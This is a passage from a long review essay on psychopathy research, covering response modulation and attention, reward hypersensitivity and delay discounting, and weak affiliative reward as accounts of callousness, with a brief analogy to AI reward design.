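Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that psychopathic people can feel fear and learn from punishment, but that once they are pursuing a goal, they fail to shift attention to information that should make them reconsider. He called this shift of attention response modulation. *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology*, by Newman, Hiatt and MacCoon, traces the idea to a 1966 chapter by McCleary on the limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the amygdala.

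### From a goal to a missed warning

In the account given by Newman and his coauthors, the possible responses to a situation compete, and the one that the brain activates most strongly is dominant. Attention goes first to whatever is relevant to that response, and other information gets only the capacity left over. Usually a cue that conflicts with what a person is doing attracts enough attention to make her pause, weigh it and perhaps change course. Someone whose attention doesn't shift to the cue carries on. For example, a burglar might break in despite the surveillance cameras.

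Suppose a third boy, Sam, wants the toy his brother is holding. Sam finds crying as unpleasant as the girl does (−10) and learns as fast. But he watches the toy when he hits his brother, so he notices the crying only one time in ten. If his brain treats the other nine blows as harmless, he unlearns most of what the tenth taught him, and his expectation settles at about −1 on average. That is far too weak to outweigh a toy worth 5, and even weaker than Tom's −3.

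Sam never catches up, no matter how often he hits his brother, so Martin's age is evidence against slow learning but not against inattention. Sam behaves like Tom, but unlike Tom, he would be upset if someone turned his head toward his brother.

In Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Ask the Expert*, Newman argues that because psychopathic people miss negative feedback, they often fail to form the associations that help other people foresee the consequences of their actions.

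On this theory, a person can have psychopathy with every social drive intact. In Byrnes's terms, Sam's reward function scores his brother's distress as bad, but only when he notices it. The essential component is an involuntary shift of attention to other people's distress during another task. An AI with the right social drives could likewise behave like Sam unless its design made it consider other people while it worked.

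The theory explains the blow in the bar better than Blair's models do. Once Martin is angry, hitting is his dominant response, and he does not attend to the stranger's alarm, the witnesses or the risk of prison. He could recite his parole conditions if asked and still not think of them when he was after something.

### Playing on after the odds change

Newman's early evidence came from games. In 1985 he, Widom and Nathan found that psychopathic delinquents were poor at avoiding monetary losses in a game where they could also win money. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* extended this to adults and showed that the deficit depended on having something to win. Schmauk's prisoners, who were normal at avoiding monetary losses, fit the same pattern if they had nothing to win.

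Weak aversion to losses could also produce that pattern, as Tom's case shows. A card game that Newman, Patterson and Kosson published in 1987 comes closer to distinguishing the explanations. Prisoners turned over cards on a computer, winning a little money on some and losing it on others, and could stop whenever they liked. The chance of winning began at 90% and fell by ten percentage points after every ten cards, so anyone who played past the fiftieth card could expect to lose from then on. The psychopathic prisoners played more cards and lost more money than the others did. In another version, where the screen kept a running record of the results and players had to wait five seconds before taking the next card, the psychopathic prisoners did no worse than the others.

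The slower game offered the same wins and losses, so if losing simply felt less bad to these men, a five-second wait should not have helped them. But the wait may have worked by letting the excitement of the last win fade, as a theory of strong reward-seeking would predict, rather than by freeing their attention. The game also did not involve anyone else's feelings, and a player who noticed that he was losing had a selfish reason to stop.

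Intelligence can affect errors in these tasks too. In *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, Epstein, Poythress and Brandon found that people with higher psychopathy scores made more commission errors, but intelligence confounded the relationship. But to explain Newman and Kosson's result, intelligence would have to affect errors only when the men could win something.

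### A red box and a letter

A player's choices in a game don't show what he felt, so Newman's group turned to startle, which had supplied some of the better evidence for low fear. In 2010 they tested 125 prisoners using signals that warned of a possible shock. When the task made the men attend to the threat, the threat strengthened psychopathic prisoners' startle blinks as much as other prisoners'. When the task directed their attention elsewhere, the threat affected psychopathic prisoners' blinks much less than other prisoners'. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used only Factor 1 scores, so the pattern was not confined to the impulsive side of psychopathy.

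Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman then investigated when psychopathic offenders fail to respond to the warning. For *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011), they showed 87 prisoners a colored box and a letter, one just after the other. A red box meant that a shock might follow, and a green box meant that none would. The men had to report the color of the box in some blocks of trials and, in others, whether the letter was a capital, which had nothing to do with the shocks. The researchers also varied whether the box or the letter appeared first.

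The psychopathic men showed a clear deficit in only one of the four combinations. Their startle response was weak when they were attending to the letter and it came first, so they were already busy when the red box appeared. When the box came first, they generally reacted to it normally, even though they had no need to look at it. The exceptions were those with a large working memory, who seemed able to keep their minds on the coming letter and ignore the box.

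The researchers inferred from this that psychopathic people have an early bottleneck in attention, which blocks whatever is unrelated to a goal once they have fixed on it. In the original theory, they fail to use a warning to change course, whereas in the later version they hardly notice the warning. Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013) add in *The interplay of attention and emotion* that such a bottleneck should also make psychopathic people good at ignoring distractions.

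Larson and colleagues repeated the task with 24 psychopathic and 25 other prisoners in a brain scanner. The psychopathic men's amygdalas responded less to the threat than the other prisoners' did, but only in the same condition, when the letter came first and they were attending to it. In that condition they also showed more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in keeping attention on a task, and this extra activity statistically accounted for the weaker amygdala response. If attention affects the amygdala's response this much, differences in attention might explain why earlier scans disagreed. But the groups were small, and a statistical link between two regions cannot show that one was suppressing the other.

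Newman was an author of all three experiments, so independent replications would be especially valuable. His theory also has trouble explaining the older evidence for low fear. If the deficit appears only when people are absorbed in another goal, psychopathic offenders should respond normally in Hare's countdown task, where they only have to wait, and in the startle experiments where men simply looked at unpleasant pictures. They responded weakly in both. Newman could reply that no one had told the men to concentrate on the threat, and that they may have turned their attention to something else. This is possible, particularly given Lykken's evidence that psychopaths are good at blunting the effect of a shock they can predict. But it would mean that they avoid thinking about threats as well as overlooking them.

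Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that psychopathic people generally ignore whatever is off task. *Differentiating Psychopathy from General Antisociality Using the P3* measured the P3, a brain wave that grows when something novel or important happens. The wave was smaller in both psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders than in healthy people. But the psychopathic offenders divided their attention between unexpected events and the targets they were looking for much as healthy people did. The P3 reflects a late stage of attention, so an earlier bottleneck could still exist, but it would have to let novel events through.

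### The meta-analysis and the reply

Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 published and unpublished samples with 7,340 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits had more difficulty adjusting a dominant response (r = .20), a link about as strong as the one between Factor 1 scores and weak responses to threat. Both main dimensions of psychopathy were related to this difficulty, which also appeared in tasks with no emotional content. Lykken's theory does not predict difficulty with those tasks, so that finding favors Newman's.

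The correlation varied considerably with the task, the measure of performance, the measure of psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. Two checks suggested that journals had favored positive results, in which case the true correlation is probably smaller. Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the theory conflicts with several replicated findings about psychopathy and is unlikely to explain the whole condition, at least in its present form. They were more hopeful that its attentional versions could help with treatment.

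Newman and Baskin-Sommers replied that the meta-analysis had failed to separate the theory from the tasks researchers use to test it. They also accused Smith and Lilienfeld of misreading what the theory predicts, misunderstanding how it had changed, and being biased toward the low-fear model. They have a point about the tasks. A bottleneck should cause trouble only when a person is already absorbed in something else, so including tasks that never create this situation would dilute a real effect. But supporters have to specify which arrangements of goal and warning count as a fair test before seeing the results, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as the wrong task.

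In 2015 Newman, Rachel Hamilton and Kristina Hiatt Racer proposed a broader theory, that psychopathy involves impaired integration. On this theory, large brain networks coordinate poorly and the person has difficulty combining different kinds of information. To be moved by what he did to his debtor, Martin would have to put together the man's face, his cry and the fact that he himself had caused both. He might register each of these and still not be affected by them as a whole. The theory can accommodate attentional and emotional problems as well as the scattered results of brain scans, but its breadth makes it harder to say which result would count against it.

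### Eyes, hands and dots

Callousness concerns other people, so responses to a red box do not measure it. Several researchers have therefore tested whether psychopathic people respond normally to others when something directs their attention.

In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues showed photographs of faces to boys in Sydney schools, 33 in one experiment and 65 in another, and asked them to name the emotions. Boys with stronger callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognizing fear, which they most often mistook for disgust or for no emotion. In the second experiment, the correlation between these traits and fear recognition was −0.36 when the boys could look freely. It disappeared (0.05) when they were told to look at the eyes, and partly returned (−0.24) when they were told to look at the mouth. The boys were told to look at the mouth last, so practice cannot explain the improvement when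 they looked at the eyes.

Eye tracking later supported the idea that these boys don't look at the most informative part of a face. In *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008), boys with strong psychopathic traits looked at the eyes less than other boys did. Among them, those who more often looked at the eyes first recognized fear better (r = .50). *Impaired attention toward the eyes in psychopathic offenders* (2019) extended the finding to adult prisoners. In *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* (2017), Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues found that a fearful face did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits.

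Other results fit less well. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared how quickly 21 psychopathic and 43 other offenders responded to faces with different expressions. The psychopathic offenders had no particular difficulty with fear, and the data were about five times as likely if expressions affected both groups in the same way as if they did not. *Boldness psychopathic traits predict reduced gaze toward fearful eyes* (Gillespie, Rotshtein and colleagues, 2017) linked boldness in violent men to looking less at fearful eyes. Bold people generally have ordinary empathy, so looking less at frightened eyes may not be enough to make someone callous.

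A person can recognize someone's fear without caring about it. Harma Meffert and colleagues came closer to measuring a feeling in 2013, when they scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched short films of hands. In the films, one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, according to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*. The researchers first asked participants to watch as they would watch a favorite movie. Brain regions that are active when people experience such touches themselves responded less strongly in the psychopathic group. When the researchers told participants to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller.

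This is the best evidence that psychopathic people have a capacity for empathy that they don't use spontaneously. It doesn't show that they care, because a brain can represent what a slap feels like without representing it as bad that someone else was slapped. A larger study also suggests otherwise. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, including 37 with PCL-R scores of at least 30, while they imagined other people in pain. The higher a prisoner's Factor 1 score, the less his amygdala and insula responded, even though he was attending to the other person's pain. (The insula is active when people feel pain or see others in pain.) Among the most psychopathic men, Factor 1 scores also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. This doesn't establish that they enjoyed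 the thought, but Decety and colleagues found no sign that imagining another person's pain was enough to produce empathy.

Attention may also affect whether psychopathic people consider what others can see. In Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers's *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), 106 male offenders looked at pictures of a room with dots on its walls. A computer-drawn figure in the room could see either all the dots or only some of them. Most people are slower to report how many dots they themselves see when the figure sees a different number, as though they can't help taking its view into account. The psychopathic offenders did not show this effect. They could still report what the figure saw when asked to, and their own view interfered with this task as much as it did for other offenders. Offenders who showed less interference from the figure's view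 also had more assault charges.

Baskin-Sommers told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopaths seem able to consider others' thoughts only when they have a goal that requires it. That describes a con man well, but the dot task may not measure thoughts about other people. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018) found the same kind of interference in ordinary adults whether or not the display was social. Laurie Santos also co-wrote the offender study. If the figure works like an arrow that draws the eye to one wall, the psychopathic men were ignoring an irrelevant arrow. This would fit the bottleneck theory but explain little about why they assault people.

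Psychopathic people may be slightly worse at understanding others when asked than this account requires. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on tests of reading other people's thoughts and feelings. The link was stronger for interpersonal and affective traits than for antisocial ones. It also held in the tests that most clearly require people to separate their own view from someone else's. Since these tests ask for a judgment about someone's mind, the poor results can't be explained just by a failure to think of other people unprompted.

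### Cause or effect

People attend to what matters to them. A mother at a noisy party hears her own baby cry and misses what the man beside her is saying. If other people's distress had never felt bad to Martin, he would have had little reason to watch for it, and an experimenter who tracked his eyes would find him inattentive. Similarly, in Blair's second model, a healthy amygdala helps a frightened face attract attention. The inattention that Newman treats as the cause of callousness could therefore be one of its effects.

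It is also plausible that the attention problem comes first. Newborns already attend to eyes, and *Mapping the Specific Pathways to Early-Onset Mental Health Disorders* argues that a child who doesn't attend to the emotions of the people he is attached to may develop poor empathy and a weak conscience as one error leads to another. On this view, a small difference in where a baby looks could lead to a large difference in what he cares about as an adult.

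*Love, eye contact and the developmental origins of empathy v. psychopathy* (2012) reports that children with callous-unemotional traits made little eye contact with their mothers. How much they made was unrelated to how coercive the mother was or how she felt about the child, which is evidence against blaming her treatment of the child. It was related to fearlessness in their fathers, which suggests that the tendency to avoid eye contact may be partly inherited. A boy might avoid his mother's eyes because nothing draws his attention there or because meeting them gives him little pleasure, and an observer could not tell which.

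If the drive is intact, he should react as other people do once his attention is directed to the right place. Prisoners who attended to a threat of shock reacted normally, which is good evidence that they could fear for themselves. The evidence for sympathy is weaker, and so far attention seems to restore it less reliably than fear for oneself. Looking at the eyes helped boys name fear, and the instruction to feel with others reduced a difference in brain activity, but imagining other people's pain still produced little response in the prisoners with the highest Factor 1 scores.

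Planned violence is an even greater problem for the theory. Martin broke the man's arm to frighten other debtors, so the man's pain was part of his plan. If the bottleneck admits whatever serves the goal, Martin should have noticed that pain. In the interview, too, he was thinking about the victims' families as he described their feelings, yet he remained untroubled. Newman could answer that after years of missing such cues, Martin lacks the associations that would make suffering move him. In that case inattention may have started the problem, but attending to the victim now would not solve it. The answer also assumes that people have to learn to find distress unpleasant. If the aversion is innate, as Blair believes, Martin should have felt it whenever he paid attention to a victim's distress.

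Researchers could test whether inattention explains psychopathic men's callousness by changing who is at risk in the experiment with the box and the letter. A red box would mean that a stranger in the next room might get the shock. If psychopathic men reacted as strongly as other prisoners whenever they attended to the box, inattention would be a good explanation. If they still reacted weakly, inattention could at most be making an already weak social drive less effective.

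## Reward hypersensitivity and the dominance of approach

In Newman's experiments, psychopathic prisoners avoided losses as well as others did, but they did worse when they could also win a reward. Newman thought the reward captured their attention, but they may have just wanted it too much. On the second explanation, psychopathic people can have ordinary fear and sympathy and still do harm, because their desire for reward is stronger than both.

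Suppose a fourth boy, Leo, finds his brother's crying as unpleasant as the girl does, notices it every time and learns as fast as she does. He differs only in wanting the toy three times as much. He hits his brother, takes the toy and feels awful, then does it again the next day.

### Gray's two systems

The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray developed the framework for this idea in the 1970s, largely from experiments with rats. He proposed that one brain system, now usually called the behavioral activation system, responds to signals of reward, or of escape from punishment, by driving the animal toward them. A second, the behavioral inhibition system, responds to novelty and to signals that punishment is coming or that an expected reward won't come. It stops whatever the animal is doing, raises its arousal and turns its attention to the possible threat. When a rat smells food in a place where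 it has been shocked, both systems are active, and the stronger one determines whether the rat approaches the food.

In Gray's theory, a rat that runs straight for the food may have weak inhibition or strong activation. When Fowles applied the theory to psychopathy in 1980, he proposed weak inhibition and normal activation, which kept his account close to Lykken's. He also proposed that skin conductance reflects the inhibition system and heart rate the activation system. That would explain why some psychopathic prisoners' palms stayed dry during the countdown to a shock while their hearts sped up. Other psychologists gave activation a larger role. Herbert Quay, for example, argued in 1993 that it overpowers inhibition in severely aggressive, poorly socialized children.

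Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the theory in 2000. In the new version, a separate system handles plain threat, and the inhibition system acts mainly when goals conflict. Weak inhibition would then cause trouble only when reward and punishment compete, as they did in Newman's games. Because this makes weak inhibition even harder to distinguish from strong activation by behavior alone, researchers turned to measuring the brain's response to reward.

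### Amphetamine and the promise of money

The best-known evidence for strong activation comes from Buckholtz and colleagues at Vanderbilt University (2010). They studied community volunteers with no history of drug abuse, which matters because drugs can change how the brain responds to reward. The volunteers completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which the researchers scored for Fearless Dominance and Impulsive Antisociality (also called Self-Centered Impulsivity).

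In the first experiment, 30 volunteers took amphetamine on one day and a placebo on another, without knowing which was which. Amphetamine makes brain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in pursuing rewards. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors and used a scanner to measure how much attached. Released dopamine competes with the tracer for the receptors, so a larger drop in tracer binding after amphetamine means the drug triggered more dopamine release. Volunteers who scored higher on Impulsive Antisociality released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Fearless Dominance scores were unrelated to dopamine release.

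The second experiment used money instead of the drug. Its 24 volunteers received a signal that they could win money by responding quickly, and a scanner recorded their brain activity while they waited to respond. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens correlated at 0.63 with Impulsive Antisociality and at −0.02 with Fearless Dominance. On the left side, the correlation with Impulsive Antisociality was weaker (0.44) and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Among the 18 people who took part in both experiments, those who released more dopamine after amphetamine also tended to show more activity while expecting money (r = 0.49).

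Neither trait predicted how the brain responded when volunteers learned whether they had won. If the result is right, impulsive people want the money more without necessarily enjoying it more, just as Leo might lose interest in the toy once he has it. The links with Impulsive Antisociality remained after the researchers controlled for general impulsiveness, novelty-seeking and extraversion. David Zald, one of Buckholtz's coauthors, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the draw of the carrot "overwhelms the sense of risk, or concern about the stick."

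But with only 24 people, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and small studies that make headlines tend to overestimate effects. *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* reports that a test of the same idea did not find the expected link between psychopathy scores and blood flow in the striatum. It concludes that the evidence for increased reward sensitivity "requires further scrutiny." The review *Born this way* cites other researchers' finding that dopamine receptors were less sensitive in antisocial people, but suggests that such studies may be picking up aggression and impulsivity rather than psychopathy.

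We also learn little about callousness from Buckholtz's results, because neither of the two scores includes the Coldheartedness scale. Buckholtz and his colleagues attribute planned aggression to a strong motivation to obtain rewards combined with a reduced sensitivity to other people's emotions. The strong motivation may explain why someone pursues a debt so hard, but even on their account, he would need another deficit to break an arm over it calmly.

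### Money now or money later

After moving to Harvard, Buckholtz was the senior author of *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy* (Hosking, Kastman and colleagues, 2017), a study of how male prisoners choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017), the team drove a scanner in a tractor-trailer to two medium-security prisons in Wisconsin and scanned 49 men. Their average PCL-R score was 23.5, according to *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders*, so the typical participant was well below the usual threshold of 30.

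Psychologists call the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it delay discounting. *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* gives the usual formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount feels worth now, and k is how steeply the person discounts. A man whose k is 0.01 values $40 in four weeks at about $31 today. A man whose k is 0.05 values it at about $17, so he would rather have $20 now.

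Hosking and his coauthors fitted a model of this kind to each man's choices, then looked for brain activity that tracked the value of what he was considering. In men with higher psychopathy scores, the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to value. Its activity at rest was also less closely coordinated with activity in the vmPFC, which may help people imagine the consequences of their actions. In less psychopathic men, closer coordination went with a weaker response to value, as though the vmPFC was limiting the accumbens's response. That relationship disappeared as psychopathy scores rose. Men with weaker coordination also had more convictions.

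Buckholtz told the Gazette that psychopathic people may "overrepresent the value of immediate reward," which would lead them to choose it more often. But *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of discounting in this sample was not significantly related to psychopathy or to convictions. The more psychopathic men's brains responded differently, but their choices were not noticeably more impatient. The choices were hypothetical and the sums small, and with 49 men the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the evidence that psychopathic people overvalue immediate rewards comes from the scans, not from the men's choices. The convictions also came before the scans, so years of crime, drugs or prison could have weakened the coordination rather than resulted from it.

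Sebalo and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of delay discounting in people with criminal convictions. Offenders generally discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people. In a New Zealand study, non-offenders on average treated $2,520 in a year as equal to $1,000 now, while offenders wanted $8,183. But the few studies of psychopathy conflict. One compared 17 psychopathic offenders with 28 other offenders and 21 non-offenders, and found no difference in their willingness to wait for a better bet. In another, of 158 prisoners, psychopathic men with low anxiety took the immediate reward less often than non-psychopathic men with low anxiety, though the reviewers rated the study as poor. Impatience for money seems common among people who break the law, whether or not they are psychopathic.

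Steep discounting may also be more relevant to the blow in the bar than to the broken arm. Among 146 recently released men in the review, those who discounted more steeply were more prone to reactive criminal thinking but not to the calculating kind. Hitting a stranger brings a moment's satisfaction at the risk of years in prison, a risk that a steep discounter might accept. Martin waited two weeks to attack his debtor, and the benefit would come later still, when other debtors heard about it.

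### The size of the striatum

Other researchers have measured the size of the striatum instead of how it responds. Korponay, Pujara and colleagues (2017), in *Impulsive-Antisocial Dimension of Psychopathy Linked to Enlargement and Abnormal Functional Connectivity*, scanned 124 male prisoners and measured striatal volumes with two computer programs. Men with higher total PCL-R scores had a larger nucleus accumbens. Most of the results involved Factor 2. Men who scored higher on it had larger volumes in several parts of the striatum, and drug use did not explain these results. Results for Factor 1 were few and inconsistent.

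Choy, Raine and Schug (2022), in *Larger striatal volume is associated with increased adult psychopathy*, pooled seven earlier samples and found that psychopathy was associated with a larger striatum (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). They then scanned 108 men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and found the same association. Adding this sample raised the pooled effect to 0.48. Impulsivity and stimulation-seeking statistically accounted for about half of the association in the new sample.

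Results from the earlier studies varied widely. In one, the nucleus accumbens was 13% smaller in psychopathic offenders than in healthy men. In two others, a larger striatum was associated with interpersonal and affective traits as well as impulsive ones. Size is also indirect evidence about reward, because the striatum also helps control movement and habits, and a larger one does not necessarily respond more strongly to the prospect of money.

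Studies of brain activity also tend to point to Factor 2, with exceptions. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* cites work by Geurts and colleagues in which psychopathic participants showed more activity in the ventral striatum while expecting a reward, which the researchers attributed to impulsive and antisocial traits. But the review also reports that Hosking and colleagues tied their findings specifically to interpersonal and affective traits, and that Pujara and colleagues found a link with every dimension of psychopathy in a group of only 18 psychopathic prisoners.

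The evidence that callousness is separate from reward sensitivity is clearer in younger people. *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence* notes that the ventral striatum often responds normally to reward in children and adolescents with strong callous-unemotional traits, although one study found a heightened response. This suggests that callousness does not require a heightened response to reward.

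### Strong pull or weak brakes

Impulsive offending could come from an unusually strong attraction to reward or from a general difficulty in restraining behavior.

Psychologists use two tasks to measure how well people can stop themselves from responding. In a go/no-go task, people press a button for most signals and hold back for a rare one. In a stop-signal task, they start to respond and have to cancel when a second signal appears. Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, pooled 17 studies of these tasks with 1,394 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits did worse, but only slightly (r = −0.143, 95% confidence interval −0.250 to −0.034). Psychopathic traits and task performance share about 2% of their variance, and Gillespie and colleagues question whether poor inhibition is a central feature of psychopathy.

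In their meta-analysis of executive functions, Burghart and colleagues found a similarly small deficit in inhibition (d = −0.20). They also cite a meta-analysis of antisocial personality disorder in which executive deficits were about twice as large as in their own. Weak inhibition therefore seems more typical of antisocial people in general than of psychopathic people.

The two analyses differ on which psychopathic traits are linked to poor inhibition. Gillespie and colleagues found no significant difference between the dimensions of psychopathy. Burghart and colleagues found that inhibition was worse with impulsive and antisocial traits (−0.23) than with interpersonal and affective traits (−0.07), but, as with executive functions overall, this difference nearly disappeared on scales built like the PCL-R. Either way, the deficit is too small to explain much of anyone's behavior.

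This does not show that psychopathic people are strongly drawn to reward, because Burghart and colleagues left out tasks with rewards and punishments. A direct test would vary the size of the reward while keeping the penalty and the response the same. People with poor inhibition should make mistakes even when they have nothing to win, and people strongly drawn to reward should make more mistakes as the reward grows. Blair's game with eight numbers came close to such a test. The psychopathic participants stood out for responding weakly to larger losses, not for responding strongly to larger rewards.

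The distinction between strong attraction to reward and poor control may also not hold in the brain. Buckholtz and his colleagues suggested that dopamine cells might react too strongly, or that other regions might fail to restrain them. The weak coordination between the vmPFC and the accumbens in the prison study fits the second possibility, in which a strong attraction to reward would itself be a failure of control. But this kind of poor control would not necessarily show up in a task that only requires someone to stop pressing a button.

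### Outweighed or absent

If reward hypersensitivity were the whole explanation, no social drive would have to be missing. In Byrnes's terms, Leo's reward function scores his brother's distress as just as bad as the girl's does, but he expects enough reward from the toy to outweigh it. On this account, the essential thing is that concern for others is strong enough to compete with whatever else the person wants, so someone with modest appetites can behave well with modest sympathy.

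A strong desire can outweigh concern for someone. A man addicted to heroin may steal from his sister's purse although he loves her, and he may feel ashamed before he has left the house. When he has no craving, he is kind to her. If Martin were like this, his concern should return when he has nothing to gain, and he should feel remorse once he has what he wanted.

The evidence on callous men suggests otherwise. Prisoners looked at pictures of people in distress in Blair's 1997 experiment and imagined other people in pain in the study by Decety and colleagues. Even with no reward on offer, the most psychopathic men responded weakly. Lack of remorse is also one of the Factor 1 traits. If Martin has dulled his guilt over the years because it kept getting in his way, as a defender could argue, his present indifference would still be a real absence of concern.

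Buckholtz does not claim to have explained that indifference. He told the Gazette that what matters about psychopaths is their choices rather than their feelings, and that emotional deficits may not be the main cause of those choices. This is a sensible priority for someone trying to reduce crime. Many of Martin's offenses, including his parole violations, may have more to do with what he wanted at the time than with what he felt about other people. But a reckless thief who feels no guilt can have the same criminal record as one who feels a great deal, and a theory of callousness has to explain the absence of guilt.

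Another difficulty is that people can be rewarding too. The rewards in Buckholtz's and Hosking's experiments were a drug and money. If a psychopathic person's brain responded more strongly to all rewards, he should also crave affection and company more than most people, and risk a good deal to keep them. He might be greedy and unreliable, but he would hardly be cold. Reward hypersensitivity could produce someone like Martin only if it excluded the rewards of being close to other people.

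## Weak pleasure in closeness and approval

Some psychologists think that callous people get unusually little pleasure from other people's company and affection. They see this as the core deficit in psychopathy, whereas Lykken and Blair asked why harming people does not feel bad to a psychopathic person.

Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, list shallow bonds and self-interested loyalty among the features that distinguish psychopathic offenders from other offenders. They add that callous children do not seem to need closeness the way ordinary children do. At the time, the evidence for this came mainly from the children's behavior, because most experiments had tested responses to distress or punishment.

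### A boy with nothing to lose

Suppose a fifth boy, Noah, dislikes his brother's crying as much as the girl dislikes her brother's, but gets little pleasure from laughing with him or being cuddled. When the girl hits her brother, he stops playing with her and she misses the game. If Noah hits his brother and his brother stops playing with him, Noah hardly misses the game.

The difference also affects what each child does about the crying. A child can stop hearing it by comforting the victim or by walking away, and Blair's mechanism does not determine which the child will do. The girl enjoys her brother's company, so she has a reason to stay and cheer him up.

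Viding described how the problem could grow in an interview with Ruairi Mackenzie for *BNA Interview Series*. She thinks some children inherit a tendency to react less to other people's emotions, including happiness and distress. This changes how parent and child treat each other, and the parent may have some of the same difficulties. For example, if a boy rarely smiles back at his mother, she may smile at him less, and he then has fewer chances to learn that being with her is pleasant.

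Twin studies offer some support for the genetic part. Viding and McCrory report that genetic differences usually account for 45% to 72% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits among young people, although one study of five-year-olds found 25%. But these estimates are for these traits as a whole, so they do not show that children inherit a weak interest in closeness.

In Byrnes's terms, the essential component would be an innate drive that makes friendly contact rewarding. This overlaps with the positive half of Sympathy Reward, in which one person's pleasure pleases another, but the two can occur separately. For example, a child could enjoy a cuddle as he enjoys a warm bath, without caring whether his mother enjoys it too.

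### Two routes to a conscience

In *The Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model*, Waller and Wagner (2019) proposed that callous-unemotional traits develop from weak sensitivity to threat (low fear) together with weak affiliative reward, the pleasure that leads people to form and keep relationships.

In *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), including Waller and Wagner, explain that a child with low fear learns too little from punishment and from the anger or distress of people he hurts. They add that a child who gets little pleasure from affection starts fewer friendly exchanges and enjoys them less, which slows the development of empathy and care.

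If callousness requires both low fear and low affiliation, the model could explain why so many fearless people are kind. Kochanska found that fearful children can acquire a conscience through gentle discipline and fearless ones through a warm relationship. A timid loner could therefore learn from discipline, while a lifeguard who is calm in heavy surf but loves her friends could learn through those she is close to. If this strong form of the model is right, neither drive is essential by itself, because each can make up for the other. A few studies support the idea, finding that low fear and low affiliation together predict callousness better than their separate effects would.

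However, the model's idea of threat is much broader than Lykken's. *Hearing a Feeling* describes a questionnaire that measures both traits by asking parents about their children. One of the threat items is whether the child "knows I am upset by the tone of my voice". A boy who doesn't know might be fearless, but he might also be inattentive or uninterested in his mother's feelings. If so, one social fault could lower his scores for both threat and affiliation. The model also leaves out the callous children who, as *Heightened Emotional Sensitivity* points out, are unusually sensitive to threat.

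### Following children from infancy

Broussard and colleagues summarize earlier studies that followed young children for a year or two. Domínguez-Álvarez and colleagues (2021) found that Spanish preschoolers whose parents rated them as fearless and low in affiliation became more callous over the following year. Waller and colleagues (2016) observed adopted toddlers at 18 months. At 27 months, adoptive mothers rated the toddlers who had shown less fear and less affiliation as more callous. Some studies tested both directions and found that low affiliation predicted later callousness more strongly than callousness predicted later low affiliation, which suggests that low affiliation comes first.

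Parenting may matter too. In one study, low affiliation at age two predicted callousness at age three when parents also showed little warmth, much as Viding's account would suggest. But when parents rate both traits, as in the Spanish study, the link between low affiliation and callousness may be partly circular, because a mother who finds her son cold will probably say so on both questionnaires.

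Broussard and colleagues reduced that problem in their own study of 978 children from poor rural areas of the United States. Visiting researchers rated the children's temperament at five ages between six months and four years. At the three youngest ages, they also put on frightening masks and recorded the children's reactions. Caregivers rated the children's callousness at age seven.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 39 temperament measures from three-quarters of the children and tested it on the rest. The model explained only 2% of the variation in callousness. In a simpler analysis that grouped the measures into five broad traits, low affiliation weakly predicted callousness (β = −0.14). It did not predict conduct disorder or attention problems. Low fear did not predict callousness (β = −0.04, p = 0.23).

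These results count against the strong form of the model, which requires both low fear and low affiliation. Broussard and colleagues advise caution about calling either trait necessary. But the measures were crude. The happiness ratings did not distinguish delight in people from delight in toys, and a toddler who ignored the visiting researcher might have been shy. Better measures might reveal a stronger link with affiliation or fear.

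### Catching a laugh

Laughter helps people bond, and most people feel some urge to join in when they hear it. O'Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, tested whether callous boys feel that urge less. They scanned the brains of 93 boys aged 11 to 16 while the boys listened to recordings that included genuine and posed laughter. Thirty-two had disruptive behavior and strong callous-unemotional traits, 30 had disruptive behavior and weaker callous-unemotional traits, and 31 were typically developing. Afterwards the boys rated, from 1 to 7, how much each sound made them want to join in or feel the emotion.

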